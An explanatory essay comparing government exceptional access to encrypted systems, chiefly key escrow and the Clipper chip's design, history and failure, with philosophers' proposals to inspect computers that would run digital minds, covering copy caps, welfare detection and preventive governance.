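# Government access to encrypted systems as a precedent for inspecting computers that run digital minds

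## What are key escrow, exceptional access and mind hosts?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers, medical records and phone photos from thieves, but it also prevents the police from reading them. Since 1993, governments in North America and Europe have tried in several ways to make sure that their investigators can still read encrypted data. Exceptional access is the general term for a built-in means of doing this when a government has legal authority. Key escrow is one kind of exceptional access, in which a third party holds a copy of the key, or the means to rebuild it, in case the authorities need it later.

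Some philosophers make a similar demand about computers that they expect will one day run digital minds, meaning AIs or emulated brains whose interests may matter morally. A mind host is a computer or data centre that runs digital minds. These philosophers argue that society would have to be able to see inside mind hosts, partly because an owner could otherwise mistreat a digital mind unseen. Encrypted phones are common and courts already rule on them, but people disagree about whether any mind host exists yet.

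### Keys and who holds them

Take a woman who backs up her phone's photographs to a company's servers. Before storing a picture, software combines the file with a key, which is a long random number, and produces data that looks like noise. The key turns the noise back into the picture. (Many systems use a pair of keys, one to lock and one to unlock. What matters then is who holds the one that unlocks.)

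The scrambling method is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key, which must be long enough that nobody can find it by trying every possible value. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. In the 1990s American export rules limited most encryption software sold abroad to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a single personal computer could find the right one within days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (roughly 3 × 10²⁶) times as many, which is too many to search. An investigator who wants the photographs therefore needs the key itself or some way round the encryption.

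Who can supply the key depends on how the company designed the service. If the company keeps the key, the woman can forget her password and still recover her pictures, but the company can also see them, as can a dishonest employee or an intruder who steals the key. If the key is only on her phone, the company can't read the pictures it stores, but she loses them permanently if she loses both the phone and any recovery code.

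Under key escrow, a user keeps using her key as usual, but an escrow agent, which may be a public body or a private firm, holds a copy. Two agents can each hold part of the key, so that neither can rebuild it alone. In 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, suggested dividing keys in this way between the government and the company that makes the product. Escrow also has private uses, such as letting an employer open an absent employee's files. It differs from a key disclosure law, under which a user must surrender a key on demand or face a penalty, because escrow covers every user in advance, while a disclosure law applies to one person, with that person's knowledge, after suspicion has arisen.

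Critics call exceptional access a backdoor, a way into a system that bypasses its normal protection. Supporters mostly reject the word. Rogers spoke of "front doors", and in 2017 Rod Rosenstein, the American deputy attorney general, argued for "responsible encryption", meaning that companies should be able to unlock their customers' data when a judge ordered it.

### What a warrant adds

A warrant is permission, usually from a judge, to search a particular place or thing for a stated reason. It is part of what lawyers call lawful access. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) explains lawful access as the legal power of the police to search and seize private spaces, such as a house, and private information, such as a browsing history. A warrant determines whether the police may search, and it can oblige a company to hand over what it has, but it cannot give the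 company an ability it lacks.

If the company holds the key to the photographs, it decrypts them and gives them to the police. If an escrow agent holds a copy of the key, the agent checks the warrant and releases that copy. If the key exists only on the woman's phone, the company can comply in full, but the police will receive encrypted data they cannot read.

Several large services now work in this last way. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting for iCloud, its online storage service, generates and stores the keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot open the accounts even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple introduced the setting in 2022 for photographs, notes, device backups and other material (MacRumors, 2025, *Apple Ordered by UK to Create Global iCloud Encryption Backdoor*).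 The MacRumors article also cites a Google spokesman, who said the company cannot read Android backups "even with a legal order".

End-to-end encryption means that only the devices at the two ends hold the keys. In a messaging app, the sender's phone encrypts the message, the company's servers pass along data they cannot decipher, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. The encryption between a web browser and a website also hides the traffic from anyone listening on the way, but the company running the website decrypts everything on arrival and can hand it over afterwards. Canada's Bill C-22 would let the government require providers to build in technical means of access, and Lyn and colleagues argue that its safeguards may protect end-to-end encryption while offering little assurance for the kind that people use whenever they browse the web. Even with end-to-end encryption, a company that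 has no readable content to hand over will often still know who holds an account, which accounts were in touch, and when.

The British government argues that encryption should not put data beyond a judge's reach. A spokesperson quoted by Martin said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car and that "the online world is no different". As a claim about authority this is reasonable, since encrypting a photograph does not entitle it to more privacy than a letter. The comparison is weaker as an account of how police get in. Police can force a door even if its builder never meant them to open it. With a well-encrypted backup, the company has to build a way in before the warrant arrives, and because nobody knows in advance who the suspects will be, it has to do so for all its customers. This is why Lyn and colleagues say that a mechanism meant for one person of interest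 weakens the security of everyone who uses the service. The British spokesperson also said that strict safeguards apply and that the government never gets direct access to a company's systems. Much of the history since 1993 is relevant to whether such safeguards work.

Escrow is only one way to give governments access. Telephone and internet companies install lawful intercept equipment, which copies a target's traffic to the authorities under a legal order. British ministers can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to keep or build the ability to help with surveillance. Client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact. Software on the user's device checks content before encrypting it and reports any matches with forbidden material.

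### Digital minds and the machines that run them

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of theses offered "very tentatively", the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) call for oversight of computers that run digital minds. They start from substrate independence, the view that a mind does not need a biological brain and that the right sort of computation on silicon could also be conscious. They conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain (software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in detail) would be conscious, and that some AIs built very differently could be too.

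John Searle argued in a 1980 paper that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, a view Bostrom and Shulman reject. Even people who accept substrate independence disagree about which computations count. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree, but they think significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. They write that it is "not obvious" whether the AIs of their day or the near future are conscious to some degree. It therefore remains disputed whether any system running today is a digital mind, and someone who sides with Searle will doubt that there could ever be one.

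Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware "capable of housing such minds", including privately owned computers. That brings far more machines within the scope of inspection than those actually running a digital mind, because the authorities cannot tell beforehand which ones those are. Exceptional access covers every phone for much the same reason.

An inspection hook is a feature built into a mind host that lets an outside authority see what runs on it, roughly as exceptional access would for a phone. The authority could use it, among other things, to enforce a copy cap, a legal limit on how many instances (running copies) of a digital mind may exist at once. Software is easy to copy, and digital minds might be too, so Bostrom and Shulman think the reproduction of such minds would need regulation, although human reproduction mostly does not.

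They hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, so counting instances is sensible. But they also hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, one instance running at ten times normal speed lives through ten days in a single day, as much in total as ten instances at normal speed. A cap on copies would limit the number of voters or claimants someone could create, but an owner who wanted more labour out of a mind could buy faster chips. An authority that cared about total experience would have to monitor speed as well as the number of instances.

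### Reading, copying and altering

A way into a computer can let whoever uses it read, copy or alter its contents. Debates about encryption often don't distinguish these powers, and with phones, treating reading and copying as the same does little harm. Someone who views the woman's photographs remotely obtains a copy of them, which harms her by exposing them but leaves her originals in place.

An escrowed key is enough to read the backup, but altering data, such as by planting or deleting a picture, also requires a way to write to the server or the phone. Investigators sometimes want the power to alter a system so that they can read it. In 2016 the FBI wanted only to read a suspect's iPhone, but it obtained a court order telling Apple to write new software for the phone to run that would help unlock it. The order also told Apple to sign the software, which means adding a mathematical mark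 that lets the phone check that the software comes from Apple.

Reading, copying and altering a digital mind would harm it in very different ways. Reading could expose its memories and private thoughts. Copying produces another instance, which the thief can run on their own machine and treat as they like. Bostrom and Shulman write that with digital minds "software piracy can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Altering a mind includes manipulating or killing it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that in a largely digital society a security breach could mean mass murder, and that an attacker who replaced a population of minds but left the hardware intact would keep everything those machines could produce.

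The power an inspection hook gives depends on how much it reveals. A complete reading of a mind's state is a copy of the mind, because it contains what somebody would need to run it elsewhere. A hook that reported only the number of running instances would reveal far less. That might be nearly enough to enforce a cap on copies, although telling an instance of a mind from other software could require some further inspection. Detecting cruelty would presumably require much more. An inspector who found cruelty would also want to stop it, which means pausing the mind or moving it to another machine. Pausing a mind interferes with it, and moving it involves copying it and deleting the original, so even an inspector who wants to protect minds may have reason to ask for the power to read, copy and interfere with them.

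### The disputes from 1993 to 2026

In 1993 the American government announced the Clipper chip, an escrow device for telephones. It had given up the chip by 1996, when President Clinton began to loosen export controls on encryption. Edward Snowden leaked information about the NSA in 2013. Around 2014 Apple and Google redesigned their phones so that the companies could no longer unlock them, and the FBI's case over the iPhone followed in 2016. In 2022 the European Commission proposed scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material, a plan widely known as Chat Control. The press reported a secret British order to Apple early in 2025, and a tribunal confirmed it in November 2026. By then European Union negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the Chat Control law, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in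 the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, found other important points still open days before the talks were due to end on 8 December. Geist (2026) reported in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that Canada's Senate voted down an amendment to protect encryption, then passed Bill C-22 by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December and returned it to the House of Commons.

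Governments have demanded access to computers for more than thirty years, and engineers and courts have had as long to find out what happens when governments get it. Nobody has built an inspection hook to protect a digital mind. Can a government require access to a system and still prevent theft, abuse and mission creep (the use of a power for purposes beyond those that justified it)? Does the answer for phones and messages also apply to mind hosts?

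## Why might a society want to inspect the computers that run digital minds?

Bostrom and Shulman state their case for inspection in a few lines, and some of its premises stand elsewhere in their list of theses. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some programs could be minds whose interests matter morally.
2. An owner could do such a mind serious wrong entirely inside a computer, where nobody else would notice.
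3. The people and firms that make and own these minds will not reliably look after them.
4. Society has a duty to consider the welfare of beings whose interests matter.
5. Any powerful enough computer could run such a mind, whoever owns it.

They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on all such computers, and that this includes monitoring private ones.

Anyone who sides with Searle will reject the first premise. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, replies that doubt doesn't excuse doing nothing. He imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what could be knocking. The other says it may be the wind and, since neither is sure, proposes to start. Bostrom calls this reckless, and he thinks it is also reckless to ignore the possibility that a computer is running a mind when cheap precautions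 are available. The example supports cheap precautions, but monitoring every capable computer in a country would be expensive and intrusive. A small chance that somebody is inside justifies such monitoring less easily than it justifies checking a building.

The claim that crimes against digital minds could be invisible is harder to dispute. The crimes Bostrom and Shulman discuss are creating a mind, imprisoning it, mistreating it, copying or manipulating it against its will, and killing it. When the victim is human, most of these crimes leave something for others to find, such as an injury or an empty desk at work. A computer running a tormented mind uses electricity and gives off heat, as it would when rendering a film, so an outsider would have trouble telling the difference.

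Bostrom and Shulman point out that the profit-seeking firms and states that own digital minds may lack the instincts that make most parents care for their children. The philosopher Bradford Saad develops this point in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*. Parents usually meet their children's basic needs without prompting, yet the law still enforces that duty when they fail. Developers have no inborn attachment to the systems they build and may not realise that one of them matters morally, so they presumably need more legal supervision than parents do.

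Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to have some counterpart to the services that protect children from abuse. The comparison supports a power to intervene inside private property. It gives less support to constant monitoring, because child protection agencies don't watch every home. They rely on teachers, doctors, neighbours and the children themselves to report concerns, and then they investigate a particular family. A mind on a private computer may never meet anyone except its owner. The law could require that the mind have a way to complain, but an owner able to edit the mind could make it content to stay silent, and Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn about engineered consent. The usual sources of suspicion are therefore missing, which strengthens the case for routine inspection over searches that require suspicion.

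Some owners might be cruel for pleasure. People already say online that they enjoy putting chatbot characters through gory or frightening scenes. Whether or not that harms anyone now, doing the same to a digital mind would be torture. The essay *Understanding Sadism* describes modern criminals who kept inventing new torments for their victims, sometimes strangers, for no evident reason beyond sadism. Such criminals have to capture a person and keep them hidden, but the owner of a mind host would need only a file. The owner could also restore the victim from a backup after each death, and might be able to redesign the victim to feel more pain than any animal can.

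The risk of theft is another reason to inspect these computers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a software pirate could kidnap a copy of a digital mind and also financially ruin the minds left behind. A group of copies might earn its living from skills they all share, so a thief who took one copy could undercut the rest. Much of a country's wealth might consist of such skills, and a single theft could put it at risk.

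### Votes, welfare payments and bad lives

One of Bostrom and Shulman's reasons for limiting how many copies people may make concerns elections. Suppose a party starts with one digital mind that reliably supports it and doubles the number of copies 16 times. It now has 65,536 loyal voters, enough to outvote a fair-sized town. Once anyone can create supporters this way, they argue, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote.

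A universal basic income would have the same problem. Human populations grow over generations, which gives a government time to adjust, but digital minds could be copied many times in an afternoon. If the fund is fixed and the number of claimants doubles ten times, each claimant's share falls to less than a thousandth of what it was.

Neither problem obviously calls for searching private computers. A mind that wants a vote or a payment has to register, and officials could do much of the checking of its identity and licence then. A copy that stayed hidden would get neither a vote nor a payment. Officials would still need some way to tell whether two applicants were separate minds or one mind applying twice, and a licence would be of little use if they could not trace its holder to a particular running copy.

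Anyone who creates minds that will have bad lives has a strong reason to keep them off the register. Bostrom and Shulman want rules against creating minds that would lack adequately good lives, whether because of how they are treated or how they are made. They also worry that an unusually compliant mind could willingly copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Saad adds that a government that promised to protect all digital minds could soon have more than it could look after, because they would be easy to copy but not necessarily easy to protect.

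### What an inspector would have to see

These aims demand very different inspection hooks. The table runs from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| Aim | What the inspector would have to see | What this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a copy cap | The number of running instances and which mind each belongs to | Very little about any mind's thoughts |
| Checking a licence | Which program is running, who runs it and for what use | The owner's business, and sometimes the mind's work |
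| Finding a stolen mind | Enough stored content to recognise it, and proof of who may hold it | Possibly its memories and character |
| Detecting suffering | Its internal states as it runs, over a period of time | Its experiences and many of its thoughts |
| Detecting abuse inside a mind's imagination | What it imagines, and whether the imagined beings are themselves conscious | Everything |

Enforcing a cap on copies of a digital mind requires a rule for what counts as one mind. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds* and left this undefined, partly because they struggled to find a suitable criterion. If one program holds a thousand conversations at once, a law could count it as one mind or as a thousand, and that choice would change what the cap allows. The count also has to cover every machine. If a mind may have 100 copies and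 inspectors find all 100 in registered data centres, one unregistered computer running 50 more puts the total over the cap. A welfare inspection has to examine each computer more closely, but it can help the minds in one building even if inspectors never reach the next.

The British licensing system for animal research, which Bostrom describes, is a working model for licensing digital minds. Each project needs a licence and an assessment of its harms and benefits, and each researcher, technician and establishment also needs a licence. An inspector could check the equivalent paperwork for a computer that hosts digital minds without examining the minds themselves. Confirming that the computer is running the licensed program requires slightly more access, but a hash would usually be enough. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different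 one. If the licence allows only certain uses, the inspector also has to find out how the owner treats the mind, which may require much deeper access.

Hashes are less useful for finding stolen minds. A hash identifies only exact copies, so a thief can avoid a match by changing one unimportant number in the file. A mind that learns also changes by itself, so a kidnapped one might not match a hash its family took a day earlier. An inspector would then have to compare memories, skills or habits, which means reading some of them. Even a certain match would not prove a crime. Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving a mind between computers can count as survival and need not be objectionable if the mind agrees to it. To tell a kidnapping from a voluntary move, the inspector needs a reliable record of consent or a private conversation with the mind.

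Suffering is even harder to detect, and access alone may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman note that what is good for an AI may be very unlike what is good for a human. An inspector could therefore see every number in the machine and still not know which ones amount to distress. The mind's behaviour is also a poor guide. Saad warns that a company could cheaply adjust an interface so that its digital minds seem happy to customers, without affecting whether they are. In *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance*, he argues that structural evidence can be manipulated too. If the law protects any system with a certain internal design, a company that wants to delete its systems freely can train that design away while keeping their abilities, and the design then stops being a reliable indicator of a mind. Companies might also fund research that favours whichever test they find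 easiest to pass.

Detecting what Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime" would require the deepest access in the table. A powerful AI might imagine other beings in such detail that they were conscious, and then abuse them. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a contented AI could play a suffering character, as human actors do, but they object if the performance creates an inner character that really suffers while the actor feels fine. The performance would look the same to an audience in both cases, so only someone who could follow the AI's private thoughts could tell them apart. Inspection this deep would treat the mind it was meant to protect as a suspect, and could threaten that mind's freedom of thought.

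A government that wanted only to protect elections would need to identify digital minds, but it would have no use for access that could detect their pain. Access deep enough to judge a mind's welfare, however, would normally be enough to identify it too.

### Preventing digital minds for now

Bostrom and Shulman assume a society that already has digital minds, whereas Saad thinks governments should try to avoid creating any, at least in the near term. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes three aims. Preventive governance is meant to stop digital minds from coming into existence. Protective governance guards the basic interests of those that exist, such as not suffering pointlessly. Integrative governance gives them a place in society, for instance through property, contracts or votes.

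Each aim requires different information. Protection depends on knowing which systems are digital minds, what their interests are and whether owners respect them, so it requires the deepest kinds of inspection in the table. Integration requires counting and identifying digital minds, because elections and labour markets depend on knowing who is who. Prevention also requires officials to recognise a digital mind, but they would look mainly at designs and at systems in development, before there was any private life to expose.

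Saad gives his reasons for prevention in *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*. Few people now care about digital minds, so a society that made many of them would probably mistreat them on a large scale, and even well-meaning people don't know enough to treat them properly. He also expects prevention to be easier to design than the alternatives and less likely to provoke political opposition. Bradley and Saad (2025) add a reason from AI safety in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. Measures that control a dangerous system could wrong it if it is also a mind.

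*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban on the creation of digital minds?* describes preventive measures milder than a ban. They rely on markers, features that count as evidence that a system matters for its own sake. Saad's examples include continual learning and having a body. Developers would submit each model for evaluation before releasing it. A model with few markers could go on sale immediately. One with more would face further tests, and above some threshold the developer would need a licence and would have to log and report how it treated the system. Saad expects many firms would avoid these requirements by building systems with fewer markers. Inspectors would then deal mostly with AI developers and could leave the owners of ordinary computers alone.

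Saad acknowledges that prevention could fail. Developers might move abroad, hide the markers, or remove them while leaving intact whatever made the system matter morally. Hiding or removing the markers would make digital minds harder for inspectors to find. Saad compares prevention with vaccination, which is worthwhile even when it doesn't stop every case. That is a fair answer to the objection that prevention would be imperfect, but private hardware remains a problem. If someone leaked or published a working digital mind, anyone with a suitable computer could run it, and a government that wanted to prevent this would again face Bostrom and Shulman's question about private machines.

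Saad would lift the restrictions when conditions improved. One condition he suggests is that researchers can read the inner workings of AIs well enough to monitor their welfare reliably, so society would learn to inspect digital minds before allowing them. Caviola and Saad's respondents were divided on a moratorium until 2040 but leaned slightly towards thinking it good. Those against it worried, among other things, that it might delay digital minds until circumstances were more dangerous.

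### Would hidden abuse be common enough?

People can already torture animals in private, and no government monitors every private building to stop them. *Understanding Sadism* notes that public torture was common in ancient Rome and medieval Europe and is rarer this century, so perhaps few owners would want to torment a digital mind. Caviola and Saad's survey asked respondents who would produce the digital minds in existence ten years after the first. The median share was 65 per cent for companies, 15 per cent for governments, 5 per cent for open-source developers and 3 per cent for a leftover category that included independent individuals. These are guesses about a hypothetical future, from a group that probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, but they suggest that individual sadists would be a small part of the problem.

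In the same survey, the median respondent thought humans would create only 37 per cent of digital minds on purpose. Most of the rest would presumably belong to organisations that did not know, or did not believe, that they had made any. An inspector could look for that kind of neglect by auditing known companies, without searching homes.

One reply is that knowing who makes a mind tells us little about who will run it. Some respondents thought copying, including by users, could become the main way of producing digital minds, and a company's product could end up on many private machines. Another reply, from Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, is that fast hardware might fit many lifetimes of experience into hours, so a rare crime could still do enormous harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million private computers could run digital minds and one owner in a million is a sadist, which makes 100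 sadists. If each torments one mind at normal speed for a year, the victims suffer for 100 years in total. If each instead torments 1,000 instances at 100 times normal speed for a year, the total is 10 million years.

That is a strong reason to care about rare abuse, but a weaker reason to monitor everybody. Each sadist in the second case needs about 100,000 times as much computing power as in the first, and that much equipment is harder to hide in a bedroom. A government worried about the largest harms could begin with big mind hosts and leave small computers alone, at least until better software let small machines do the same work. But that policy would leave the single victim in the bedroom unprotected. Child protection services don't ignore a child because there is only one, and anyone who accepts Bostrom and Shulman's comparison will want the government to have at least the power to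 search a private machine when it has grounds for suspicion.

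## How did the Clipper chip work, and why was it abandoned?

The Clipper chip, the American government's attempt to build escrow into telephones, began as a response to one product.

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. If both people on a call had one, they could press a button and the boxes would digitize and encrypt their speech. The boxes used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard method of encryption, with a 56-bit key. AT&T offered them to business executives at $1,295 each, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). Police who tapped such a call could not have understood it.

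The FBI wanted AT&T to use a different chip, which the NSA had designed so that investigators could decrypt the calls. In a memo of 23 December, *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600* (FBI, 1992), J. R. Davis urged the bureau's director, William Sessions, to try one last time to get approval from the outgoing Bush administration. Davis worried that the Clinton administration might disown the plan if news of the "exploitable" chip came out during the change of president. The following February, Sessions told the National Security Council in *Clipper Encryption* (1993) that AT&T would have made 10,000 of its DES boxes by April. He proposed that the government buy 9,000 with the new chip inside, for about $1,000 each, probably using money seized from criminals.

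AT&T agreed and recalled the DES version. President Clinton announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. His officials had seen three options, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the American government. They could do nothing and perhaps lose the ability to wiretap. They could promote encryption weak enough to break, which would leave everybody's secrets poorly protected. They chose the third option, which was to promote strong encryption and keep copies of the keys.

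### Export licences as leverage

No American law stopped people in the United States from encrypting their calls, so the government used export controls to influence manufacturers. The law classed encryption as a munition, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T when the company adopted Clipper, recalls that even offering free encryption software for download required an arms licence.

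The export rules also affected what Americans could buy at home. According to *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007), most big American companies sold more than half their products abroad. Making a separate version for each market was expensive, so a company that couldn't export strong encryption had good reason to leave it out altogether. With Clipper, such companies could sell strong encryption at home and abroad if they accepted escrow.

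The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) said only that officials expected to grant export licences for escrowed products case by case. A year later, most foreign customers could buy these products after an initial review. But AT&T also sold a version of its phone with its own exportable cipher and no escrow, so even Clipper's main commercial partner had another way to sell abroad.

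### What the chip contained

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, so it had 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) times as many possible values.

Each chip also held three numbers that its owner could not change:

- a 32-bit serial number, different for every chip
- an 80-bit unit key, also different for every chip
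- an 80-bit family key, the same in every chip

Mykotronx, the company that designed the chip, programmed a unit key into each one at its factory in California. The key stayed the same for the life of the chip.

When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a new 80-bit session key, and the chip in each phone used it with the Skipjack algorithm to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also used its unit key to encrypt a copy of the session key for the government, then sent that copy with the call in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field.

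| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets the government decrypt the call |
| Serial number | 32 bits | Shows which chip made the call, and so which unit key to request |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check that the field is valid |

Before sending the field, the chip encrypted all of it again with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a field that passed the check. The designers intended this to stop people from using Skipjack without sending the government's copy of the key.

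The two layers of encryption gave investigators two levels of access. With the family key alone, they could learn which chip was in use, but they also needed the unit key to understand the conversation. An inspection hook could conceivably have similar layers, so that an official counting digital minds would not automatically be able to read them.

### A wiretap from start to finish

The fullest public account of the procedure comes from Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, published in 1994. Neither was a detached observer. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets federal technical standards. NIST was one of the two escrow agents, and a division of the Treasury was the other. A wiretap would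 go as follows:

1. The police obtain a court order and take it to the telephone company, which passes the suspect's calls to a monitoring site.
2. If the calls seem to be encrypted, an officer runs them through a "Decrypt Processor", a PC with a special circuit board. The machine unlocks the access field with the family key and displays the chip's serial number.
3. The police send the serial number to both escrow agents. They certify which agency is investigating, what legal authority it has and how long the wiretap may last. A government lawyer confirms that a court or statute has authorised it.
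4. At each escrow agent, two officers open a double-locked safe, find the half-key for that serial number and copy it to a floppy disk.
5. Two officers from each agent carry the disks to the monitoring site by hand. They check that the Decrypt Processor is the one on the certificate, then load the half-keys and type in the date when the wiretap expires.
6. The machine combines the half-keys to rebuild the unit key. It uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.
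7. When the wiretap ends, the police erase the unit key and send both agents confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the agents report this to the Justice Department.

The police could record calls while they waited for the half-keys and decrypt the recordings afterwards. They needed only one phone's unit key to hear both sides of a conversation, because both phones used the same session key.

The chip's unit key was permanent, so anyone who kept it after a court order expired could still decrypt any call made with that chip, past or future, provided they could intercept it. An industry group raised this weakness during the public consultation. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that it was a matter for administrative procedures and that later chips could include a technical control. At first,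 therefore, the time limit on a wiretap depended on an officer remembering and choosing to erase the key.

### Why half a key was useless

Cutting an 80-bit key in half and giving each agent 40 bits would be insecure, because a thief who stole one half could find the other by trying every possible value.

Clipper's designers used an operation called exclusive-or instead. It compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose, to keep the example short, that the unit key is the four bits 1011. A computer picks four random bits, say 0110, as the first half-key. It then takes the exclusive-or of the unit key and the first half-key, which gives 1101, and this becomes the second half-key. Applying exclusive-or to the two halves gives back the unit key:

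| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second half-key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a thief steals the first half-key, 0110. The unit key would be 0110 if the missing half were 0000, and 1001 if it were 1111. Each of the 16 possible missing halves gives a different unit key, so the thief cannot rule out any key or treat one as more likely than another. The same is true of a thief who steals only the second half. In the real system, each half-key was 80 bits long, the same length as the unit key, so a thief with one of them would still have to search all 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) possible keys.

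Splitting each unit key between two escrow agents protected it from one dishonest or careless agent, but not from collusion between the two. Splitting also gave no protection inside the Decrypt Processor or the factory workstation that generated the keys, because the whole key had to exist in both places. NIST acknowledged that two-party control had not been among the chip's original design criteria and said that procedures would provide it. Officers from both escrow agents had to be in the room during programming, and if one of them stepped out, everyone had to leave.

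### The government's case and the public's objections

Officials argued that Clipper would protect people better than DES did and give the police no new legal powers. Nobody had to use it. Two agencies would have to cooperate before anyone could recover a key, and the government said openly that it would hold the keys. It also invited five outside experts, including Denning, to examine Skipjack. They found no significant risk that it had a hidden trapdoor or that any known method could break it.

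Diffie and Landau count two letters in favour of the standard and 300 against. The letters were partly the result of a campaign, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments NIST received from companies and individuals. The count is therefore weaker evidence of general opinion than it might seem, but the objections still needed answers.

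Those who objected to the secrecy of the design included 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals. They argued that users couldn't trust a cipher they weren't allowed to study. NIST replied that Skipjack had to be secret because otherwise someone could build it into a product without the escrow feature. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, and as late as 2009 nobody had published a way to break the full version, so the critics' suspicions about the cipher itself look mistaken. Their general complaint was still sound, since buyers in 1993 had no way to check. The secrecy was also unlikely to last. According to NIST, one version of the chip at the time would resist specialised laboratories for only one to four years if they spent $1 million to $4 million.

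Clipper was also expensive, because keeping its cipher secret required tamper-resistant hardware. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the initial price of a programmed chip as $26, and the finished phones cost over $1,000. Encryption software cost almost nothing to copy. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. American courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, so even if every one had involved a Clipper phone, the running costs alone would have been nearly $14,000 per wiretap.

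Eight industry organisations warned that the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. A foreign bank had little reason to buy a phone whose keys two American agencies held when it could buy one without escrow elsewhere. NIST pointed out that American companies could keep making other encryption products. But the export rules still restricted many of those products, which gave companies a reason to consider Clipper in the first place.

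Some respondents asked why criminals would use a phone that the government had announced it could tap. NIST answered only that the administration wanted to make strong encryption widely available and affordable. Supporters elsewhere replied more convincingly that criminals also have to talk to banks and suppliers, who might use Clipper. That argument works only if Clipper is in use nearly everywhere. The administration hoped Clipper would crowd out products without escrow, but it could not ensure this while the scheme remained voluntary.

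Officials had recognised the problem before the announcement. In *Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), staff from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department told the National Security Council that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and concluded that a law requiring this was necessary. Two months later the White House presented Clipper as voluntary, and in 1994 NIST said that the administration would not propose new laws limiting encryption. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals had asked for guarantees that Clipper was not a first step towards banning the alternatives. Their worry was reasonable, although the administration never proposed a ban based on the paper.

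A voluntary inspection mechanism for computers that run digital minds would have the same weakness. An owner who wanted to torment a digital mind would choose a computer that lacked the mechanism.

### Few sales and a gradual end

In 1994 Blaze found that the integrity check on the access field was too weak to guarantee that the government could recover the key, and the New York Times reported this on its front page. Denning and Smid replied that the weakness was no practical threat to live calls on AT&T's phones. The weakness was still a serious embarrassment, because the government had justified both the secret cipher and the expensive hardware as ways to enforce escrow.

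It is less clear how far this finding explains Clipper's failure. When a former intelligence official blamed public distrust of the government, Blaze replied that the government had abandoned the chip because of technical vulnerabilities. But in his 2011 retrospective, he thought escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism, because the market would never have accepted the cost. The later explanation fits the sales better, because a flaw in enforcing escrow gave officials a reason to lose interest but would hardly have put off customers who already disliked escrow.

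The Clipper chip also had very few customers. The National Research Council reported that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure phones by early 1996, in four versions, two of which had no Clipper chip. Diffie and Landau write that the FBI bought 9,000 Clipper phones to get the market started and that manufacturers built very little else with the chip. If AT&T's total includes those 9,000 phones, the FBI bought 60 to 90 per cent of the phones AT&T sold. Most of the government's phones then sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note accompanying photographs of the device.

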